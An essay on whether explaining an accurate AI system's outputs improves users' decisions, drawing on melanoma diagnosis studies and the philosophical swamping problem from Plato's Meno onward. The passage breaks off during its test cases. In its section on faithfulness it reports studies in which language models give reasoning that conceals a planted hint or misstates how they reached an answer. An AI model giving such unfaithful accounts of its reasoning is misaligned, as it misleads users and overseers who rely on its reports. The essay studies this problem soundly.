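# Does Explaining an Accurate AI System's Outputs Improve Users' Decisions?

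## Accurate systems, explanations and the decisions they serve

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that develops ways to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the demand for explanations back to MYCIN, a 1970s medical system with a substantial explanation component. People often want explanations because they expect that someone who knows why a system gave its output will make a better decision with it. Researchers dispute whether this is true when the system is already accurate.

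A dermatologist might examine a dark patch on a patient's back that is either a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. Her clinic has an AI system that was right on 95 of every 100 lesions in testing. She uploads a photograph, the screen shows only the word "melanoma", and she sends the patient to have the lesion removed. In a second version of the case, the screen also outlines the lower left of the lesion and lists two features there, grey patterns and thick branched lines, and she sends the patient for the same operation.

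If the lesion was a melanoma, the patient got the right treatment both times, and it is hard to see how the explanation improved the decision. (The puzzle resembles the swamping problem in epistemology, which asks what a justification can add to a belief that is already true.) But the doctor does not know that the lesion is a melanoma when she decides. It could be one of the five lesions in 100 that the system gets wrong. In that case, the outline and the text might look odd enough to make her stop, or convincing enough to make her dismiss her own doubts. So the question is whether, over many patients, doctors who see the explanation make better decisions than doctors who see only the diagnosis.

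### What "right 95 times in 100" tells the doctor

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a system's output is correct, measured on a stated set of cases, and it can change when the set changes. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, calls for test sets that represent the conditions of expected use. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) measured their system's balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of melanomas it catches and the share of moles it correctly identifies as harmless. The system scored 86.5% on their internal test images and 76.9% on images from a clinic that they had kept out of the training data. In 100 cases split evenly between melanomas and moles, a doctor at that clinic who relied on the higher figure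 would expect 13 or 14 errors, but the system would make about 23.

A system's accuracy doesn't guarantee that any single output is correct, or even determine how likely that output is to be correct. Suppose the dermatologist's system correctly identifies 95% of melanomas and 95% of moles, and that one lesion in 100 at her clinic is a melanoma. Out of 10,000 lesions, the system flags 95 of the 100 melanomas and 495 of the 9,900 moles. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but only 95 of the 590 lesions it flags, about 16%, are melanomas. When the screen shows "nevus" (a mole), it is right more than 99.9% of the time. A doctor who reads the accuracy figure correctly can still greatly overestimate the risk by assuming that a flagged lesion has a 95% chance of being a melanoma.

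Reliability is a process's tendency to give correct results across the conditions in which people use it. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to measure consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and the severity of failures separately from accuracy. They study AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, but the measures also apply to other AI systems. To measure consistency, they run each task many times, compute (2*p* − 1)² from the task's success rate *p*, and average the results over tasks.

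Two diagnostic systems that are both 95% accurate on the same 100 lesions can have different scores on this measure. If a system has a 95% chance of being right on every lesion, each time anyone runs it, its score is 0.9² = 0.81. If it is always right on 95 lesions and always wrong on the same five, all on palms and soles, its score is 1. A doctor who has noticed this pattern can ignore the system on palms and soles, but she has no such rule when the errors are scattered. A perfect score doesn't make the second system reliable, because its accuracy would fall sharply in a clinic that saw mostly palms and soles.

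Users usually cannot judge an AI system's output by inspecting the system itself. A system is opaque when its users, and often its makers, cannot say why it gave one output and not another. Opacity depends on who is looking. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes systems that are opaque to the person a decision affects. Where these systems use machine learning, they are typically opaque to the expert too, who may not know what pattern in the data the system picked up. An opaque system can still be highly accurate. Image classifiers, for example, can pick up rulers and surgical ink marks, which tend to appear in photographs of suspicious lesions. A classifier that relied on them could score very well until it was used in a clinic that photographs its patients differently.

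### Kinds of explanation

An explanation is information, supplied with an output, about why the system produced it. Four kinds come up again and again in the research.

Feature attribution marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output. On a photograph this is a heat map or an outline; for a loan application it might be a ranked list with income at the top. The doctor learns which region the system relied on but has to guess what mattered about it. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, call this the interpretability gap. If she finds a suspicious feature inside the outline, she will assume the system used it, and she may be wrong. Their system narrows the gap by naming features as well as locating them, and it outputs "melanoma" when it detects at least two from a fixed list. The screen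 in the opening case follows that design.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. Martens and colleagues give the loan example "If your income were higher than $3,000, your loan would have been approved". For the skin lesion, a counterfactual might be that the output would have been "nevus" if the patch had been all one colour. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same output, and whoever supplies the explanation chooses which to show. A bank could show an applicant the counterfactual about income and withhold an equally true one saying that the loan would also have been approved if the applicant's gender were different.

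Explanation by similar cases shows earlier cases next to the new one. Here, it might show the four old photographs that the system rates as most similar to this lesion, each with its biopsy result. Doctors are used to comparing cases, but the similarity a doctor notices may not be the one the system computed.

Written reasons come mostly from language models, which are trained to produce text. These models can write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the third side is 13 cm and that the sides add up to 30 cm. A reader can check each step of this argument, which isn't possible with a heat map, but that check doesn't show whether the steps record what produced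 the answer.

### Faithful and merely convincing

A faithful explanation correctly reports what led the system to its output. Barez and colleagues require it to identify all the causally important factors and describe correctly how they relate, but not to record every internal computation. If someone adds a false hint to the triangle question, saying that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32, a model may copy the hint, answer 32 cm, and present its usual tidy derivation without mentioning the hint. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues review, which tested two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only about 39%.

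Unfaithful reasons can accompany correct answers too. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, but when asked for its method, it described carrying digits the way children learn to at school. However, Barez and colleagues acknowledge that tests with planted hints can overstate the problem, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes earlier findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. A doctor reading a single paragraph of reasons cannot tell from the paragraph whether they are faithful.

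Checking whether an explanation matches how a system behaves takes an experiment. In the 2024 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues scrambled the pixels that their explanations marked as important and measured how much the system's output changed. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach for language models. In 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code would return. The suspected cause was that the code called its two inputs "max" and "min", which suggests a range. When the inputs were renamed "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 attempts. This result strongly supports the explanation as a prediction of the model's behavior, but the experiment did not examine the model's internal computation. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the compelling explanations that their method produces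 to be partly wrong, and they score only the results of the experiments.

A convincing explanation is one that people find reasonable, often because it resembles what they would have said themselves. Researchers often choose between explanation methods on this basis, but Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) argue against doing so in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* In their example, doctors use a model that is 90% accurate, and a more convincing style of explanation raises the share of outputs they accept by five percentage points. If the added persuasion is unrelated to whether an output is correct, a tenth of the extra acceptances are errors, so doctors accept five more wrong outputs in every 1,000 cases (10% × 5% = 0.5%).

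The same calculation also implies that doctors accept 45 more correct outputs, which Jin and colleagues leave out. Whether the doctors' decisions improve overall depends on what they would have decided in those 50 cases and on how much harm each kind of mistake does. But the main criticism still holds, because an explanation that is equally persuasive for right and wrong outputs cannot help anyone tell the five wrong outputs from the 45 correct ones.

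An explanation can be faithful even when the output is wrong. It might reveal that the system relied on a ruler in the image, which is useful if the user can understand the explanation. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) make success depend on an accurate prediction, a faithful explanation that meets the user's needs, and a user who understands it and uses it properly.

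### Three comparisons

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both overreliance, which is following incorrect outputs, and underreliance, which is rejecting correct ones. Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from CORA, a language-model system, and could revise their own. Physicians who were initially wrong kept a wrong answer 35.7% of the time when CORA was right, and those who were initially right abandoned the right answer 35.4% of the time when CORA was wrong.

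Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Every physician saw the answer and the citations together, so it is unclear how much the citations contributed. Physicians who judged that a citation supported CORA's answer were far more likely to adopt a correct answer (76.9% against 34%) and far less likely to resist an incorrect one (34.8% against 92%). The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions. Because the physicians' own judgements determined how the cases were grouped, other differences between the cases may account for part of the gap.

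Three conditions need to be distinguished: the user alone, the user with the system's output, and the user with both the output and an explanation. The 2024 melanoma study, with 116 clinicians, included all three.

| What the clinician sees | Mean balanced accuracy | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| The image only | 66.2% | – |
| The image and the system's diagnosis | 72.3% | +6.1 points |
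| The image, the diagnosis and an explanation | 73.2% | +0.9 points, not statistically significant |

Someone who compared the top row with the bottom one would report that explainable AI improved diagnosis by seven points. Nearly all of that came from the diagnosis. To measure what an explanation adds, the right baseline is the middle row, AI-only support, in which users see the output without an explanation. (The clinicians went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice or fatigue may have shifted the last figure a little; the follow-up study of 2025 did find a small significant gain.)

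Many studies of AI assistance don't include a condition in which users see the AI's output without an explanation. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, for example, physicians included a correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of consultations without help and in 75% with an AI assistant. This comparison is useful for evaluating the assistant, but it provides no evidence about the effect of explanations.

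### Whose interests

The dermatologist is the user, who receives the output and makes the decision. The patient is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. The developers who built the system are a third party, and an explanation can help one of the three but fail the others. A developer looking for faults wants to know that the classifier reacts to rulers across thousands of images. The dermatologist needs an explanation she can judge for a single case in about a minute. A decision subject such as a rejected loan applicant may want to know only that another $200 of income would have changed the result. A list of 100 weighted features would be useless to her, even if every weight were correct.

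Martens and colleagues identify at least five purposes for explanations, including winning acceptance for a system, justifying individual decisions, exposing faulty reasoning and improving the model. The dispute about accurate systems is mainly about whether explanations improve the user's decision, because high accuracy seems to leave the least room for improvement there. An explanation that didn't improve a doctor's decision might still be something she owes the patient, and it might still help a developer repair the system.

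### Better decisions, confident decisions and popular systems

A better decision is one that is more likely to be right by a standard other than how the decision-maker feels about it, such as a biopsy for skin cancer. When the clinicians in the 2024 study received explanations in addition to AI support, their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by about 12% and their trust in the system by about 18%, but their accuracy hardly changed. They also agreed with the system slightly more often. Ideally, they would have agreed less on images where the system was wrong, but agreement on those images rose from 63% to 67.9%, though the rise could be due to chance.

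A doctor who is confident in a correct diagnosis may act on it sooner, and one who distrusts an accurate system discards correct outputs. But confidence improves decisions only if it rises more for correct outputs than for incorrect ones, and earlier research summarised in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) found physicians' confidence unrelated to their diagnostic accuracy. Trust ratings are no more reliable. In the 2024 study, they averaged 7.55 when the system agreed with the clinician and 4.8 when it did not, so they largely reflected that agreement. If a hospital asked its dermatologists which version they preferred, it would probably buy the one with explanations without knowing whether they would miss fewer melanomas with it.

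## The swamping problem in epistemology

When the diagnosis was already right, the explanation on the dermatologist's screen seemed to add nothing to her decision. Epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, has a similar but much older puzzle. Most philosophers think that knowledge is true belief plus something else, such as good reasons for the belief, and that this addition makes knowledge better than true belief alone. But if good reasons matter only because they lead to true beliefs, it is unclear what they add to a belief that is already true.

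### The road to Larissa

The classic version of the puzzle is in Plato's *Meno*. Socrates describes two guides on the way to Larissa, one who knows the road and another who has never travelled it but has a true opinion about which road it is. Both get their party there, and Socrates concludes, in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation, that "true opinion is as good a guide to rightness of action as knowledge". Meno objects that a man with knowledge will always find the way, while a man with true opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates answers that the second man will be right for as long as he holds his opinion. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more highly than true opinion, and even why the two differ.

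In *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding* (2003), Kvanvig compares the case to a boy who thinks his baseball bat hits better because Ken Griffey Jr. signed it. The bat would hit just as well without the signature, and a true belief seems to get the traveller to Larissa just as well without whatever would make it knowledge. Kvanvig still thinks there is a strong presumption that knowledge is worth more than true belief. He uses this presumption to test theories of knowledge, which must both survive counterexamples and be compatible with some account of why knowledge is valuable.

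### A good cup of espresso

Several philosophers have argued that reliabilism fails this test of value. In its simple form, reliabilism holds that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and her belief comes from a reliable process. She doesn't have to be able to give reasons. Olsson sets out this version in *Reliabilism as Explicating Knowledge* (2012) and traces it back to F. P. Ramsey. On this view, a guide who can see Larissa from a hilltop knows the way, because good eyesight is a reliable process, but a guide who picks the right road by tossing a coin does not.

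Zagzebski, in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* (2003), compares true belief to espresso. A reliable espresso machine is good because espresso is good. Reliability has no value by itself, since a tap that drips reliably is no better for being reliable. A good cup of espresso from a reliable machine is therefore worth no more than an equally good cup from a faulty one. If beliefs are like espresso, a true belief from a reliable process is worth no more than the same belief from a lucky guess.

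Finding another admirable quality in the source of a belief doesn't solve the problem. Coffee tastes the same even if the machine that made it is a beautiful antique. The problem also arises outside reliabilism. Zagzebski quotes Laurence BonJour, who thinks a believer must have access to her own reasons but holds that justification is valuable only as a means to truth. If he is right, a true belief gains no value from also being justified.

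Kvanvig calls this effect swamping. In a passage that Goldman and Olsson quote in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge* (2009), he argues that a beautiful work of art is no better for also being likely to be beautiful. The likelihood of beauty is valuable only because beauty is, so the value of the beauty swamps the value of the likelihood.

Goldman and Olsson reply that the principle, as Kvanvig states it, is too broad. A person with $1,000 is better off if she also has a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of paying another $1,000, even though a chance of money is valuable only because money is. A good principle should forbid counting the same value twice. Someone who owns a lump of gold and a bank certificate for it would make that mistake if she thought the certificate doubled her wealth. The lottery ticket does add value, because it could pay $1,000 that its owner doesn't already have.

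### Three claims that cannot all be true

Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, gives a narrower principle, which applies only when a single item has both the means and the end. The lottery ticket is no counterexample to it. His version of the argument comes down to a conflict between three claims, each of which looks plausible by itself:

- Justification, reliability and similar properties are valuable only as means to true belief.
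- If a property is valuable only as a means to some good, it adds no value to a thing that already has that good.
- Knowledge is sometimes worth more than mere true belief.

To see the conflict, suppose a traveller correctly believes that the left-hand road leads to Larissa and has excellent reasons for thinking so. If she lost those reasons but kept the belief, she would lose nothing of value, because the reasons were valuable only as a means to a true belief, which she still has. The same goes for her good eyesight and for anything else that separates knowledge from true belief, provided that it too is only a means to truth. Her knowledge was therefore worth exactly as much as the true belief alone. Since the argument doesn't depend on the details of the example, knowledge is never worth more than mere true belief.

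Giving up any one of the claims removes the conflict. Veritism is the view that true belief is the only basic good in epistemology and everything else is a means to it. Pritchard argues that the swamping problem is really a problem for veritism, because the conflict arises for any property that is valuable only as a means to true belief, whether or not reliability is part of knowledge.

### Beliefs that stay put

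Plato's own answer draws on a legend about the sculptor Daedalus, whose statues ran away unless someone tied them down. A loose statue was not worth much, however fine it was, because its owner would soon lose it. Likewise, Socrates thinks true opinions do as much good as knowledge while they last, but people lose them easily. When someone works out why her opinion is true, she ties it down, and it becomes knowledge.

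The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the example of a road to Larissa that at first seems to go the wrong way. A traveller who merely has the right opinion about the route may lose confidence and turn back, while one who knows the way is more likely to keep going. Plato therefore holds that reasons are valuable both for getting a true belief and for keeping it long enough to use it.

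Some true opinions last long enough without reasons to support them. A stubborn traveller, for example, may walk the whole way without doubting the route. Socrates grants, just after describing the statues, that true opinion is no less useful than knowledge while it is guiding an action. Plato therefore needs to explain why knowledge would usually last longer. Olsson points out in *The Value of Knowledge* (2011) that Plato's explanation depends on his theory that learning is recollection, which few people now accept.

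Beliefs can also last too long. If a flood washes the road away, the traveller should stop believing that it leads to Larissa. Olsson describes Sherrilyn Roush's argument that knowledge is valuable because it helps a person keep an appropriate state of belief as circumstances change, which sometimes means giving a belief up. This improves on Plato's answer, since someone who knows why the road leads to Larissa is better placed to notice when it no longer does. But the benefit comes from what happens later, and it doesn't make the belief any better on a day when the road is open and the traveller arrives.

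### The next fork in the road

Goldman and Olsson base their main reply on later cases. A driver who doesn't know the way to Larissa has to choose correctly at two forks, and her only help is a navigation system. In one version the system is reliable, and in the other it is unreliable but happens to be right at the first fork. Suppose the reliable system is right 90% of the time and the unreliable one 50%. In both versions she has formed one true belief about the route after the first fork, but her chance of getting the right directions at the second is 90% with the reliable system and 50% with the unreliable one, so she is in a better position with the reliable system.

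According to this reply, a means to true belief can still add value once a true belief is present. Even if reliability is valuable only because it leads to true beliefs, it can lead to more than one. Olsson finds the same idea in David Armstrong, who wrote in 1973 that a man with mere true belief was right this time but is likely to be wrong if the same sort of situation comes up again.

The extra value depends on four conditions: similar problems come up again, the same method is available, the person tends to reuse it, and a method that is reliable in one situation tends to be reliable in similar ones. Goldman and Olsson think these conditions normally hold. Olsson, Tjøstheim and colleagues (2023), in *The Cognitive Basis of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Value Problem for Reliabilism*, acknowledge that the original paper gave no detailed evidence for this, and set out to provide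 it. There are exceptions, such as someone who is about to die and will not form many more beliefs. But Goldman and Olsson claim only what is normally true, and note that money is valuable even though people are sometimes murdered for it.

Pritchard accepts that reliable ways of forming beliefs are worth having, but objects that this doesn't show that a particular true belief is better for having come from one. A machine that will make good coffee tomorrow is worth having, but that doesn't make today's cup any better. Goldman and Olsson can answer that they are comparing the whole situation of knowing the way with that of merely being right about it, and that knowing is better. This seems correct, but it doesn't answer Pritchard's point about the belief itself.

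Brown (2012), in *The Utility of Knowledge*, uses decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, to show exactly how far the reply works. He assumes veritism and measures the value of learning something by how much it raises the expected number of a person's true beliefs. Write *Vᵢ* for the proposition that belief *i* is true. The value of learning *X* is then

*u*(*X*) = Σ [*p*(*Vᵢ* | *X*) − *p*(*Vᵢ*)],

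where the sum runs over all the person's beliefs. If she has only one belief, learning that it is true raises its probability to 1. Learning that it also came from a reliable process can't raise the probability any further, so reliability is swamped.

With two beliefs, reliability can add value beyond the truth of the first. Suppose that, before the trip, the driver's system was equally likely to be the 90% kind or the 50% kind. Learning that it was right at the first fork raises the chance that it is the 90% kind to about 64%, and the chance that it will be right at the second fork to about 76%. The expected number of correct directions is then 1.76. If she also learns that the system is the 90% kind, the expected number rises to 1.9. But if she learns that both directions were right, the number is two whichever kind of system she has, so its reliability adds no further value.

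Brown then imagines two people, Dee and Dum, who have both died. Throughout their lives they held exactly the same beliefs, all of them true. Dee formed hers by an impeccable method, while Dum consulted something like an astrologer and was extremely lucky. Neither will form any more beliefs, so Dee's reliable method can't lead her to more true beliefs in the future. A veritist has to say that their lives were equally good epistemically. Brown expects many people to feel that Dee's was better, and Goldman and Olsson's reply can't explain why.

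Goldman himself prefers another reply. He suggests that people first value good motives because they lead to good actions, and then come to value them for themselves, even when no good action follows. The same might happen with reliable ways of forming beliefs, in which case reliability would no longer be valuable only as a means. But this doesn't happen with every useful thing. In Goldman and Olsson's aspirin example, relief from a headache is no better for having come from a pill. Pritchard's counterexample is the miser, who has come to love money for its own sake but is wrong to. Goldman and Olsson's psychological hypothesis about how people come to value reliability could be true even if those people are making the miser's mistake.

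### Knowledge as an achievement

Virtue epistemologists explain knowledge by the abilities or character of the person who has it. Many of them distinguish successes that are due to skill, which they call achievements, from lucky ones. Suppose an archer shoots skilfully, a gust of wind blows her arrow off course, and a second gust blows it back onto the target. She shot skilfully and hit the target, but not because of her skill. These philosophers hold that achievements are valuable for their own sake in a way that lucky successes are not. According to John Greco and others, knowledge is an achievement because the person has reached the truth through her own ability. They therefore hold that knowledge adds something to true belief that is valuable not only as a means to truth, and they can explain why Dee's life was better than Dum's.

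The espresso comparison is still a problem because, as Zagzebski points out, coffee doesn't taste better when the machine deserves credit for it. She concludes that a belief is more like a person's act than a machine's product, and an act can be better or worse because of its motive. Someone who returns a lost wallet out of honesty does something better than someone who returns it for fear of being caught, though the owner gets the same wallet back. In Zagzebski's view, love of truth can improve a true belief in a similar way.

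Other philosophers think that an object's history can add to its value even when the object is separate from its source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which people value for its own sake and more than an exact replica. This shows that the general principle behind the espresso argument has exceptions, but not that true beliefs are among them. Someone could reasonably think that a true belief, like a cup of coffee, gains no value from how it was produced.

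A case from Jennifer Lackey is harder to deal with. A visitor arrives at the station in Chicago, asks the first adult she sees for directions to the Sears Tower, and gets the right answer from someone who knows the area. Most people would say that she now knows the way, but she is right mainly because of the passer-by's abilities. If this is knowledge without an achievement of her own, the value of achievement can't explain why it is better than a lucky guess. Olsson thinks the case is inconclusive because the visitor deserves some credit for choosing a sensible person to ask, and Lackey agrees that she does. But if so little credit is enough for an achievement, it is less clear why such achievements should have much value. People learn much of what they know by asking someone, so virtue epistemologists can't dismiss the case as unusual.

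Another example seems to show achievement without knowledge. A man drives through a county full of painted barn fronts and happens to look at a real barn. He is right because his eyesight is good, so he seems to have an achievement, but many philosophers have denied that he knows he is looking at a barn. This objection has weakened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites one study in which over 80% of participants said that the person in such a case knows, and another in which most professional philosophers agreed.

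### Understanding in place of knowledge

Kvanvig accepts that virtue epistemologists can explain why knowledge is better than mere true belief, but he doubts that it is better than everything that falls short of knowledge. Suppose vandals turn the signpost to Larissa the wrong way and the wind happens to turn it back. A traveller who follows it has a true belief and a good reason for it, but she is right by luck, so most philosophers would say she doesn't know the way. Examples like this are called Gettier cases, and a definition of knowledge needs some condition to exclude them. According to Riggs's review of *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*, Kvanvig argues that the better a condition handles these cases, the more complicated and artificial it gets, and the harder it is to see why anyone should care whether a belief meets it.

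Kvanvig proposes that understanding has the special value. He defines it as having a body of mostly true information and grasping how its parts explain one another. A traveller who sees how the roads follow the river and the hills has this grasp, while one who has only memorised a list of turns does not. Kvanvig thinks that understanding, unlike knowledge, is compatible with luck. In his example, lightning strikes a swamp and creates Swampman, a creature that already has a body of information and a grasp of how it fits together. Swampman's beliefs are true by accident, so they aren't knowledge, but Kvanvig holds that it understands. If he is right, a definition of understanding needs no artificial condition to exclude luck.

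Kvanvig allows that knowledge is sometimes better than true belief, but he denies that the advantage belongs to knowledge in particular. Berit Brogaard objects that he compares understanding a subject with knowing a single fact, when he should compare it with knowing the subject. Understanding a subject requires beliefs that fit together and knowing a single fact does not, but knowing a subject requires them too. That requirement therefore can't make understanding a subject more valuable than knowing it.

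The swamping problem could also return. If grasping how the roads fit together is valuable only because it leads the traveller to more true beliefs about them, it adds no value once she has those beliefs. Kvanvig therefore needs another reason why understanding is valuable. Pritchard suggests that understanding and wisdom, unlike plain true belief, may be part of what makes a life go well.

### Doing without the extra value

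Some philosophers reject the claim that knowledge is worth more than true belief. Crispin Sartwell holds that knowledge simply is true belief, so it can't be more valuable. Kvanvig answers with an example that Sartwell himself raises, in which a woman believes that 2 + 2 = 4 because a voice in her head told her so. Her belief is true, but it is hard to accept that she knows it on that basis. Goldman and Olsson think Sartwell is right about one loose sense of "knowledge". Asked how many people in a room know that Vienna is the capital of Austria, most of us would count everyone who has the information, wherever they got it. But the problem remains for a stricter sense of the word.

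Even in the strict sense of knowledge, the evidence that it is worth more than true belief is weaker than philosophers tend to assume. Goldman and Olsson point out that nobody has observed ordinary people consistently rating knowledge above true belief, or choosing it when offered both. Philosophers mostly infer this extra value from their own theories of what knowledge is. According to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, anyone who denies the extra value should ideally explain why it seems to exist.

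Edward Craig's account of why people have a concept of knowledge could help with this. He suggests that they need it to pick out reliable informants. A traveller looking for directions wants to ask someone who knows the way, since she can't tell in advance whose opinion is right. Once she has the right directions, the informant's reliability makes no difference to that journey. Perhaps knowledge seems more valuable than true belief because people often have to choose between sources before they find out who was right.

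John Hawthorne's lottery example seems to show that knowledge has special value, but there is a simpler explanation. A woman correctly believes that her ticket has lost, purely because the odds are so long. If she throws it away without checking the result, she seems to be reasoning badly. If she had read the result in a reliable newspaper, throwing it away would be fine, even though a misprint is more likely than a win was. Hawthorne concludes that people should act only on what they know, so a true belief with excellent odds behind it isn't enough. But checking takes almost no effort and might reveal a fortune, and once the newspaper has printed someone else's number, a win is even less likely than before. The woman's mistake is to skip an easy and useful check, which explains the example without giving knowledge any special value.

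Pritchard recommends that veritists make a more limited denial, accepting that knowledge is worth no more than true belief from a purely epistemic point of view, where only truth counts, but adding that it may still be worth more in practice. This removes the contradiction. It also brings back Socrates' original challenge, which was about practical value, since both guides get their party to Larissa. Veritists still have to say what the practical benefits are. The most likely candidates are the two already described: beliefs that last as long as they should, and more true beliefs later on.

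### When a belief is "already" true

J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis attack the principle that a means adds no value once its end is present. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argue that anyone who accepts it should also accept that a means adds no value when its end has not come about. Justification, as a means to true belief, would then add no value to any belief, true or false, which is absurd.

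In *All swamping, no problem* (2020), Bjelde responds that the principle is harmless if evidence, rather than truth, is the only basic good. Anyone who started out caring about truth would have to concede a lot to accept this. *A novel Process Reliabilist response to the Swamping problem* (2023) keeps truth as the only basic good and appeals to how beliefs from reliable processes fare in other possible circumstances.

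Brown's account suggests a solution with fewer drawbacks. Suppose all you know about two cups of coffee is that one came from a reliable machine and the other from an unreliable one. You would choose the first. Then you learn that they taste equally good, and you no longer mind which you get. Only your information about the coffee has changed. Brown says that reliability had signatory value, meaning that it was a sign of something good, like the yellow skin of a ripe banana. A sign is no use to someone who already knows what it indicates.

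If swamping works this way, justification adds nothing for a person who already knows whether a belief is true, but it can be very valuable to everyone else. A belief's being true is not enough to make its justification worthless, so the absurd conclusion that justification never adds anything no longer follows. Socrates' example is persuasive partly because he tells Meno at the outset that the second guide's opinion is correct. A traveller at a crossroads whose two guides point in different directions doesn't have that information, and she would do well to ask each of them how he knows.

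## The swamping argument applied to AI explanations

A dermatologist who reads "melanoma" on her screen is in much the same position as a traveller asking the way to Larissa. If the advice is right and she follows it, the reasons behind it seem to make no difference. Put as an argument against explanations, the puzzle has five steps:

1. The user's aim is to make a correct decision.
2. An explanation has value only as a means to that aim.
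3. The output is correct, and the user follows it.
4. A means adds nothing once the user has reached the end it serves.
5. Therefore, the explanation adds nothing.

The first four steps are premises. Suppose the lesion is a melanoma and the doctor removes it because of what the screen shows. She has made a correct decision, which by premise 1 is all she wanted. By premise 2, the outline and the list of features could only have been useful for helping her reach that decision. She has already reached it, so by premise 4 they add nothing.

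Nobody seems to have published this argument about explanations for users. The version here is adapted from the swamping problem in epistemology, and premise 4 comes from Pritchard's version. In *The Epistemic Alignment Problem of Machine Learning*, Boge mentions the swamping problem while discussing which values matter in science, but he doesn't use it to argue against explanations.

The argument also depends on the assumption that following a correct output produces a correct decision. This is nearly always true for melanomas, because doctors almost always remove them, but a patient who is dying of something else may be better off without the operation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) includes help with trade-offs in its list of things that a recommendation alone doesn't provide. The cases below leave out trade-offs, which favours the argument.

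### Similar arguments in print

Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, comes closest to this argument. He argues that an explanation has "no additional ethical value" once a user can check the output independently. By ethical value he means such things as control, autonomy and safety. Anyone can see whether a picture contains a cat, so a list of the features behind the label "cat" gives the user nothing. Robbins thinks the same is true when a system flags a mole as cancerous. The doctor will order a biopsy, and the result will matter far more to her than learning that the system responded to the mole's edge. He allows that explanations can have epistemic value, for instance by pointing researchers to a previously unknown sign of skin cancer.

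The swamping argument requires only that the output be correct, while Robbins requires that the user be able to check it. His version is safer for that reason, but it works better for pictures of cats, which a user can check by looking, than for moles. Doctors biopsy lesions that look dangerous. If the system labels a lesion a "nevus" (a benign mole) and the doctor agrees, nobody takes a sample, and a wrong output may go unnoticed until the cancer has spread. The doctor could biopsy every lesion to check the system, but would then have little use for it.

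*Should AI Models Be Explainable?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, gives an example from the university's Nigam Shah. An algorithm predicts that a patient will die within 24 hours. It is too late for treatment, so the doctor needs to call the family. Shah says that she doesn't need "the whole fancy explanation" for this, only to know that nine of the last ten such predictions were right. He isn't assuming that this prediction is correct. His example is persuasive because the doctor should call the family even if the algorithm has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, so an explanation is unlikely to change what she does. It would be less persuasive if she were deciding whether to stop treatment.

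Unlike the swamping argument, which treats the explanation as redundant, Robbins's earlier paper, *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (2019), argues that a demand for explanations makes the AI redundant. Robbins argues that explanations are useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable for a decision, and that such people could write those considerations into ordinary software. But recognising a bad reason takes much less knowledge than listing all the good ones. A doctor who learns that the system relied on a ruler in the photograph knows that something is wrong, even if she could never write down rules for diagnosing melanoma.

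### Five test cases

If a system never makes a mistake, two doctors who always follow it will make the same correct decisions about every patient, even if only one of them sees explanations. The swamping argument holds in this case, but only because both doctors follow the system. A doctor who didn't know the system was perfect might overrule it whenever she disagreed, and explanations could then improve her decisions by changing her mind.

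Suppose the system is right about 95 lesions in 100, and both doctors again follow every output. Each makes 95 correct decisions, and in those cases the explanations make no difference. In the other five, the output is incorrect, so premise 3 is false and the argument doesn't apply. If an explanation made the second doctor reconsider one of those five, her total could rise to 96. She could gain at most five correct decisions this way, or one if the system were 99% accurate. For users who would otherwise follow every output, explanations can correct fewer decisions as systems become more accurate.

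In the third case, the lesion is a melanoma, the system labels it "melanoma", and both doctors remove it. One doctor sees a faithful explanation, that the system reacted to a surgical ink mark. The other sees a false one, which lists grey patterns and thick lines that are visible on the skin but had no influence on the output. The two decisions are equally good, as the argument implies. The faithful explanation was riskier for this patient, because a doctor who learned about the ink might have dismissed a correct diagnosis. The false explanation causes harm later, when the doctor who saw it trusts the system after it labels a harmless mole "melanoma" because of ink beside it.

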